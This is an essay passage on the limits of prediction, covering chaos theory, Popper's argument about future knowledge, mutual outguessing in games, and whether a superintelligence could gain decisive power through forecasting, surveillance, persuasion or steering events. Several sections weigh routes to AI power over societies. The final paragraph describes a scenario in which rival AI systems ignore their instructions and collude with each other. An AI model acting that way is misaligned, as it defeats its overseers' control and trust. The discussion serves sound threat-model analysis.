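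2. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, doubling again and again at roughly regular intervals.
3. Even a tiny error therefore becomes large after a limited number of doublings, and the forecast is then no better than a guess based on past averages.
4. Societies are chaotic, so nobody can predict the details of their distant future.

The best evidence that errors grow this way comes from research on the weather. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied equations for fluids whose motion never repeats itself. The motion stays within fixed bounds, so the fluid must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow almost the same path as before and go on repeating itself. Since the motion never repeats, small differences must grow. Lorenz applied this to the atmosphere and called prediction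 of the sufficiently distant future "impossible by any method" (quoted in *From Poincaré to May*, 2021).

A rule with no randomness can show the same behaviour. One such rule takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 1 minus itself, multiplies the result by 4, and repeats. After 12 steps, a starting value of 0.3 gives 0.55, while 0.3001 gives 0.15. If the second starting value is 0.3000001, the two results still agree after 12 steps, but after 22 steps they are 0.68 and 0.98. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller delays the divergence by only ten steps.

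If errors double every *D* days, a measurement *k* times more precise extends the forecast by *D* × log₂(*k*) days. A measurement 1,000 times more precise therefore adds about 10*D* days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

Weather may be harder to predict than this formula implies. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that Lorenz reached this conclusion in 1969, when he considered how motions of different sizes affect one another. Forecast errors double about every three days for large storms, faster for individual clouds, and faster still for the small eddies inside clouds. Each increase in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. In Palmer's illustration, a model gives good forecasts for 7 days, and halving the size of its grid squares adds 3.5 days. Halving them again adds 1.75 days, and so on, so the total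 never exceeds 14 days.

| Increase in precision or detail | Extra days if errors always double every three days | Extra days in Palmer's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 times | 30 | 7.0 |
| 1,000,000 times | 60 | 7.0 |

Palmer acknowledges that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such an absolute limit. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that the popular image of a butterfly in Brazil causing a tornado in Texas is implausible because of friction between air molecules, but they treat this as a separate question from whether small errors grow.

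An AI model can seem to escape the limit because it has not learned how small errors grow, so its stability is poor evidence that the real system is predictable. Palmer describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the initial errors in weather forecasts a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models, these errors grew very quickly, as the theory predicts. In an AI model they hardly grew, probably because its training data contained no examples of such small errors.

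### AI Impacts on chaos

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what any possible mind can predict. They imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics. Quantum uncertainty would prevent it from measuring anything perfectly, and chaos could turn atom-sized errors into large ones surprisingly quickly.

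According to AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. An initial error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Launching the ball a thousand times more precisely than that would make only about four more bounces predictable.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts pinball with two other games. Most people play noughts and crosses perfectly, so greater intelligence doesn't help. In chess, computers have shown that people were far from the best possible play. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, though a machine could beat people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

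### Whether societies are chaotic

People often cite stories about chance in history as evidence that societies are chaotic. In 1914, for example, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near an assassin, and the First World War followed. But nobody can observe what would have happened if the driver had gone the right way. Another crisis might have started a similar war.

Demonstrating chaos would require starting the same society from two almost identical states and measuring how quickly they diverged. The parallel music markets come closest to this, but each market had different visitors, and van de Rijt's reanalysis suggests that early differences tended to shrink, whereas in a chaotic system they would grow.

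AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds some of the clearest evidence of chaos in road traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid and which sometimes flows chaotically. Some studies also report chaos in financial markets, but markets have so many variables that it is hard to tell chaos from noise. AI Impacts leaves it to historians to determine whether one person can have a lasting effect on history.

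The evidence about individuals is also mixed. Single neurons can behave chaotically under realistic conditions. Researchers disagree about whether normal activity across the whole brain is chaotic. Brain activity during an epileptic seizure clearly is chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict what a brain will do, even a second ahead.

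It may still be possible to predict what a person will do next year. Someone's exact pattern of brain activity on Monday morning may be impossible to predict, but they will probably still go to work. Small disturbances often die out. Xu and colleagues note that interactions can amplify or weaken the effect of an event, so researchers may know how a system usually responds but not how strongly it will respond to a particular event.

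The claim that societies are chaotic remains unproven. It is plausible for some processes, such as traffic, but nobody has measured how quickly a small error grows in a forecast of an election or a child's education. Without such a measurement, researchers can't tell how much of the error in those forecasts chaos makes unavoidable.

### Averages that stay predictable

Even if societies are chaotic, their averages may be easy to predict. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Similarly, for almost any starting value, half the results in a long run of the number rule above will be above 0.5, though nobody with a slightly inaccurate starting value could say which ones. Lorenz noted in 1963 that the statistics of turbulent fluids are often regular.

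Heninger and Johnson accept that averages can be predicted in simple chaotic systems. In more complicated ones, the averages can change unpredictably, or the system can settle into one of several long-run patterns depending on how it starts. If a minor incident decided whether a country became a dictatorship, for example, forecasts of its average income and crime rate might fail too. Predicting averages also does little to help predict a single event, such as whether a particular war will start.

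A forecaster with enough power over a chaotic system can sometimes make it predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod that hangs from another swinging rod. Its motion can be chaotic, but a fast vibration can hold it upright. Traffic engineers do something similar when they design roads to keep cars moving smoothly. AI Impacts agrees that control is possible, as long as the controller can correct errors faster than they grow.

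### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which doesn't depend on measurement errors:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will come to know in the future.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that nobody can know today what they will discover only tomorrow. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To predict it, this person has to explain what a wheel is, and by then has already invented it.

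Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as people. A machine predicting its own future results would have to produce them first, so they would no longer be in the future.

Popper's logic does, however, allow a predictor to know what other people will learn later, even though it cannot know in 2030 what it will itself first learn in 2031. Suppose that in 2030 it works out something that human scientists would otherwise first discover in 2040. It has then both made the discovery and predicted theirs. If it kept the discovery secret, it could also try to forecast when the scientists would catch up and what they would do with the knowledge.

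The argument therefore applies to every predictor, but only to predictions of that predictor's own future knowledge. This limit could still make history unpredictable if events depended on what the predictor, or an equally capable rival, would discover next.

Intelligence alone may also not be enough to make a discovery early. Someone who wants to know whether a new drug causes harm after ten years may have to give it to people and wait. They could avoid the wait only if they already knew enough about the human body to calculate the result. Otherwise, they would lack the information they needed, however well they reasoned.

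The best objection to Popper is that forecasters can often predict progress without knowing how people will achieve it. In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling, although he couldn't have described all the inventions this would require. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. For example, the tournament forecasters gave AI systems little chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025. But a forecast can be useful even if it is only roughly right about when a discovery will come and what effect it will have.

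Popper accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, but he rejected theories meant to predict the overall course of history. His argument matters most for forecasts over decades, when new technology can change economies and wars. It does little to explain why researchers predicted school grades or arrests so poorly, since these depend much less on discoveries made after the forecast.

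### Opponents who outguess each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose a player chooses by tossing a fair coin. If the opponent guesses heads with probability *q*, the chance of a correct guess is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½. This holds for every *q*, so greater intelligence cannot improve the opponent's chance of guessing correctly.

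This is called a mixed strategy, because the player mixes the two choices at random. It limits any predictor that can't observe or calculate the source of the randomness. A predictor with a fast enough camera might work out how a tossed coin will land, but according to standard quantum theory, it couldn't work out when a radioactive atom will decay.

Each player can still predict the other's probabilities perfectly. When both have the same $1 at stake, the only stable outcome is for each to choose heads half the time, and both can work this out. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that predicting even the probabilities can be impossible when the players don't know each other's preferences.

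In their example, the loser buys the winner a prize, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and the prize depends on which coins the players chose. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. For players who think only about the current round, the argument has four steps:

1. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Otherwise, the player always picks the better one.
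2. If neither player randomises, one of them is going to lose. If that player's forecast were accurate, they would see this coming and switch. For both forecasts to be accurate, at least one player must therefore be randomising.
3. Heads and tails seem equally good to a player only if their forecast of the opponent has one exact value, which depends on the player's own preferences.
4. Players base their forecasts on past rounds, not on each other's hidden preferences. The chance that a forecast has exactly the right value is zero, so at least one player must be forecasting badly.

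Suppose, for instance, player B wins when the coins differ. She values a win at 1.1 if she played heads and at 1 if she played tails, and she values any loss at −1. She will randomise only if she thinks her opponent's chance of playing heads is exactly 21/41, or about 51.2%. If she thinks it is 51%, she will certainly play heads, and if 52%, she will certainly play tails.

The economist James Jordan had already used this kind of reasoning for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, whatever their initial beliefs and however they learn from past rounds. They proved that in a class of such games, at least one player will never learn to predict the other, no matter how many rounds they play. That player's forecasts will be substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. Young (2007) explains in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*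 that prediction is difficult because learning about an opponent changes what there is to learn. The opponent can see how the learner behaves and respond.

The theorem doesn't rule out a better-informed player predicting a worse-informed one. It assumes that both players are perfectly rational and learn about each other only from past choices. Someone who also knew the opponent's preferences and way of learning would have an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that players always choose the better option, however small the difference. People who choose almost at random when two options seem nearly equal would avoid the problem in the third and fourth steps.

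Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may see regular patterns in such a game. In matching pennies, if each player responds to how often the other has chosen heads so far, the long-run frequency of heads for each player settles at the value that game theory predicts. The observer could forecast these frequencies even while the players keep failing to predict each other.

Real people are easier to predict than ideal players because they are bad at randomising. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built simple machines that beat people at matching pennies by finding patterns in their choices. One common pattern is switching too often. If someone switches between heads and tails 60% of the time, an opponent who always predicts a switch will be right 60% of the time.

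Practice and high stakes reduce such patterns but don't always remove them. Mark Walker and John Wooders reported in 2001 that professional tennis players at Wimbledon varied the direction of their serves well enough to win about equally often on either side, but still switched sides more often than chance would produce. A person who knows about this weakness can toss a coin instead, which limits anyone who can't see the coin to 50% accuracy. Mutual outguessing therefore seriously limits forecasts of conflict and competition, but not most forecasts of people's lives, because a general deciding where to attack has a good reason to be unpredictable and a family deciding whether to have a child doesn't.

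### Ignorance that people could correct

In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Sornette (2025) argues that much of what people call unpredictable is not inherently so. He attributes a lot of uncertainty to constraints that people create, such as institutions that ignore warnings, biased thinking and badly chosen questions. He also argues that forecasters often fail because they try to predict the wrong level of detail. Nobody can follow every air molecule in a room, for example, but a simple formula relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature.

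Sornette and Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 disasters and found that people had often concealed information about the danger. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its rubber seals increased sharply in the cold. Managers ignored the trend and launched at 2°C. Only people who hadn't seen or understood the data would have found the danger hard to foresee. Such failures limit only poorly informed forecasters, unlike a well-hidden coin toss or the errors that chaos amplifies, which limit everyone.

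Sornette's claims about financial crashes are more controversial. He says that markets show warning signs before a crash, such as accelerating growth and different assets rising together. He also says that his research group warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. But he lists these successes without saying how many false alarms there were, which matters because someone who predicted a crash every year would also have warned of every real one. Another problem is that if investors came to trust the signs, they might sell earlier and change the pattern.

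Sornette doesn't claim to predict exactly when a crash will happen, and compares a good forecaster to a doctor who recognises that a patient is at risk without knowing when they will fall ill. This is compatible with much of what Heninger and Johnson say, since they accept that some patterns in chaotic systems are predictable and that a superintelligence might find more of them. The two sides mainly disagree about how much people lose when they can predict the pattern but not the event. A bank regulator may need to know only that a market has become fragile, but an investor who sells two years too early could lose money even if the warning was right.

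## Whether a superintelligence would face the same limits

The forecasters in these studies were people, statistical models and AI systems about as good as the best humans. Their poor record suggests an argument that a far more intelligent AI would be less powerful than many people fear:

1. The outcomes that decide who holds power, such as elections, wars and revolutions, have low prediction ceilings.
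2. The ceilings would stay low whatever information a superintelligence gathered.
3. To gain decisive power through foresight (enough to prevail over everyone else combined), a superintelligence would need predictions more accurate than those ceilings allow.
4. Greater intelligence would therefore not bring decisive power through foresight.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to forecasting. An AI that invented a new weapon or broke into its rivals' computers could gain power without forecasting politics any better than people do. The premises are also open to doubt.

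### Whether political events have low ceilings

Researchers have measured the accuracy of forecasts for many social outcomes but have rarely been able to estimate the highest accuracy possible. They used a simulation to estimate it for births, and it was well above the accuracy of the best real forecasts. Nobody has a comparable simulation of elections or wars.

In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), Daniel Reeves argues that forecasting accuracy is tightly limited and that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather. A 2010 study he co-wrote compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only 3% lower for sports and 6% lower for films, which suggests that a cleverer forecaster could have done little better.

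Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports leagues deliberately make results uncertain, for example by capping salaries to keep teams evenly matched. Reeves and his co-authors had tested a version of this objection by looking only at football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The typical error in those games was 13.0 points for one market and 13.5 for the simple model, so the market was still only slightly more accurate.

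Alexander also points out that political questions have been easier to predict than sports. Professional forecasters on Metaculus have a Brier score 0.13 better than someone who always says 50%, while the sports markets were 0.04 better. Some of the gap comes from political questions that are nearly settled in advance, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The comparison shows that a typical Metaculus question is more predictable than a football game, but not how much more accurate the forecasts could become.

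### The dispute over the human level

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people are already close to the limit. They argue that machines far surpass people at chess because people are slow at long calculations, and that few real-world tasks depend on this kind of speed. They believe that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error is irreducible. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

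Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their prediction is imprecise. It isn't clear how much allowance to make for well-known human flaws such as poor calibration, so an AI that beat people only by avoiding these flaws might not refute the prediction.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members accept that some error is irreducible but see no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. They suggest that someone looking for the limit would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010, and teams of superforecasters in 2020. They add that there is no particular reason why evolution would have given people the best possible Brier scores.

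This history shows that people can easily place the limit too low, but it doesn't show how much forecasting could still improve. Runners can keep breaking a record for a century even if the improvements keep getting smaller. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that the limits to forecasting could be anywhere, including exactly where forecasters are now. Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure the limit either.

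Members of both camps later wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience of the real world, which would slow its development, whereas the AI Futures members expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI would also be slow to learn how societies work, however well it reasoned.

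The results of 2026 have not settled the dispute. AI systems drew level with the best human forecasters, but Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified, because the Forecasting Research Institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

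The results are stronger evidence against the view that language models would stall well below the human level. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and might be the wrong tool for the job. A year later, he wrote in Telling the Future that they were close.

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, treats forecasting as a test case for AI in general. If AI levels off at the human level at forecasting, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and scientific research, at least for the near future. Reeves disagrees, because he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting but eventually far better at most other things. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so a machine's failure to beat people at it wouldn't be evidence about the machine's abilities.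 Reeves is talking about the next couple of years, and allows that a superintelligence might not face the same limit.

### How much a better forecaster could gain

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He estimated how far by analogy, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI's lead over people resembled prediction markets' lead over simple models, the best possible AI would score 56. If it resembled the lead of Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters, the score would be 65. An analogy with chess gives 85.

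He then translated these scores into probabilities. If a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event happens, the three AIs would on average have given it 54%, 56% and 62%. Alexander describes some of his inputs as guesses, and the analogies can't show where the ceiling is, but they help estimate what a modest improvement would be worth.

The improvement is larger than it looks. If such events happen half the time, a calibrated forecaster who averages 54% on those that happen must average 46% on those that don't. The forecaster could get these averages by saying 36% on half the questions and 64% on the rest, and would then win 64% of even bets against the market.

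| Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce it | R² | Even bets won against the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 36% or 64% | 0.08 | 64% |
| 56% | 33% or 67% | 0.12 | 67% |
| 62% | 25.5% or 74.5% | 0.24 | 74.5% |

An R² of 0.08 would be a poor result in the Fragile Families Challenge, but a gambler or general who was right 64% of the time while everyone else was guessing would have a considerable advantage. This challenges the premise that decisive power requires predicting more accurately than the ceilings allow. A superintelligence might only need to get closer to the ceiling than its opponents do.

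### Gathering more information

The hardest premise to test is that the limits on accuracy would stay low whatever information was available, because researchers have used only the information they could get. In the Dutch births competition, asking people about their plans improved forecasts more than adding millions of cases did. A superintelligence might be able to learn many people's plans without asking them.

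AI companies are already looking for information that their competitors lack. Hindustan Times reports that the start-up Mantic gives its system specialised paywalled datasets, while Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which pundits its system should rely on. A more powerful AI might also read private messages or follow people's movements. An outsider might put the chance of a coup this month at 1%, while someone who could read the generals' messages might put it at 90% or close to zero.

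Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an AI could quickly learn how societies work. They argue that this would probably require interacting with people and organisations or even experimenting on them, and that societies won't allow such experiments to expand rapidly. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that an AI better at learning from limited data might extract useful knowledge from them. An AI could plausibly learn what people believe and intend from conversations, but it may not be able to learn the effects of a new tax or a new kind of weapon from them, because nobody has seen those effects yet.

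Even a superintelligence that was very good at spying couldn't get some information. Private messages can't reveal a decision nobody has made, the result of a coin an opponent hasn't tossed yet, or a disturbance that is too small to measure but that chaos will later amplify. People who suspect surveillance can also lie or stop writing things down.

The most useful information may also appear only shortly before an event. The generals' messages might reveal a coup a week ahead, but not five years ahead, when some of the generals were still junior officers and weren't considering one. Surveillance would therefore raise the limit on accuracy most for short-term forecasts, and would be most useful to someone who could act on them quickly.

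### Reacting faster

An actor who can respond quickly doesn't have to forecast as far ahead. Suppose support for a government drifts up and down at random, so the typical forecast error grows with the square root of the time span. A party that needs 25 days to prepare a response must forecast 25 days ahead. Its typical error will be five times that of a rival that can respond in one day, even if both forecast as well as possible.

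This advantage already shows in betting and finance. Alexander explains that a person may need several hours to find a mispriced bet and several more to work out how to bet on it, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can act on them fast.

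Narayanan and Kapoor think superhuman speed matters in few other areas. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system.

Thinking faster also helps little when action is slow. If an army needs two days to decide on a response and 28 to move its troops, an AI that decided instantly would still have to forecast 28 days ahead instead of 30. By the square-root rule, its typical error would fall by only about 3%. It would gain much more in a missile attack or a cyberattack, where deciding may take longer than acting. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover these cases. The AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to any arms race.

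### Steering events

Another way around a limit on prediction is to control the outcome. A central bank can predict its own interest rate better than any outside forecaster because it sets the rate. If a superintelligence could influence enough people, it might not need to predict what they would have done otherwise.

The best recent evidence that AI could have such influence is Hackenburg and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In its experiments, AI was better at changing attitudes than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more.

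AI was also better at getting people to give money to charity. It raised donations by between 16.6 and 26.0 percentage points (the 95% interval) relative to a control group, compared with 6.6 points for the canvassers. The people it spoke to rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions and explaining what a donation would achieve.

These results count against the idea that skilled people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Persuading an official to hand over a password, or a soldier to fire on a crowd, could be much harder.

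Hackenburg and colleagues also don't show that AI could control a whole society. Their participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, and no one was trying to persuade them not to give to the charity. In an election, each side can argue back, and many people won't listen to either. If AI persuaded one voter in 100 to switch sides, the gap between two candidates would change by two percentage points. That would decide a close election but few others, and the losing side could copy the method before the next election.

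Steering also requires the AI to predict what its actions will cause. Alexander, writing again on Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes this from ordinary conditional forecasting. Someone might correctly predict that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election, but only because a recession that has already begun is helping them win. In that case, making them lose would not help the economy. AI systems have been tested mostly on ordinary forecasts, so their success is weak evidence of how well they can choose actions.

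Sceptics can therefore reply that political interventions have unpredictable effects. A campaign to discredit a leader may win the leader sympathy, or bring down the government and put someone worse in power. An AI could partly deal with this by taking small steps and adjusting after each one. This would work only if the effects appear soon enough to correct and the mistakes are reversible, which may be true of an advertising campaign but not of an assassination.

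### Many small bets or one large one

An actor whose predictions are barely better than chance can still gain a lot by acting on many of them. Suppose an AI makes equal bets at even odds and wins 52% of them. Its expected gain is 4% of the stake per bet. If the bets are independent, its expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of bets, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number.

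| Number of independent bets | Expected gain, in stakes | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 32 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 100 | 99.997% |

The AI is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000 bets, but the same skill would barely help in one decisive gamble, which the AI would still lose 48% of the time.

Reinvesting the winnings makes the difference even greater. If the AI bet 4% of its money each time, it would typically have about 3,000 times as much after 10,000 bets. But real opportunities run out much sooner. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Theo Summer, Preseen's other co-founder, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander asked him whether he could multiply his money by a similar factor again, to more than $100 billion. Summer said no,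 because his AI had already taken the easy profits and people with similar systems were competing for what was left.

Financial trading is the closest real activity to the 10,000 bets. Parts of politics and war are similar, since a party can test thousands of advertisements and an army makes many small decisions about patrols and supplies. A coup or a nuclear first strike is much more like the single gamble. An actor with a small advantage should prefer many small contests, but a weaker opponent has a reason to force one large confrontation, where that advantage matters least.

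Unlike winnings from bets, the effects of political victories also don't simply add up. A party that wins 52% of the seats in a parliament can often control the whole government, so a small advantage may bring a lot of power. But an army can win most of its battles and still lose the war if it loses the capital in one of its defeats.

Sceptics can also object that political bets are rarely independent. A scandal or recession affects all of a party's candidates at once. If the correlation between any two bets is *ρ*, then *n* bets are as reliable as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the 10,000 bets are as reliable as about 99 independent ones. The expected gain is still 400 stakes, but the standard deviation rises from 100 to about 1,000, and the chance of finishing ahead falls to roughly 65%. Adding more bets would hardly help, because at this correlation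 no number of bets could be more reliable than 100 independent ones.

### Rivals with their own AI

A 52% success rate is an advantage over particular opponents. If those opponents acquire an equally good AI, the rate falls back to 50%, however intelligent both systems are. Alexander expects this to happen in prediction markets, where bots will end up competing to take money from poorly informed sports fans.

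In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that adversaries, especially nation states, can match the most advanced AI within months. A trader could profit from a lead of that length. At 200 bets a week, three months would allow 2,600 bets, with a total expected gain of 104 stakes. But a country that holds an election every four years might not hold one in that time.

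If the AI Futures Project is right about AI research, even a short lead could be decisive. Its members expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within the next 2 to 10 years. If the leader entered this loop first, it might widen its lead before rivals could copy its methods, then use that lead to develop new technology as well as to make better forecasts.

Rival AIs would also limit each other only if each served its own side. In the worst version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China try to use AI systems to defend against each other, but the two systems ignore their instructions and make a deal between themselves.
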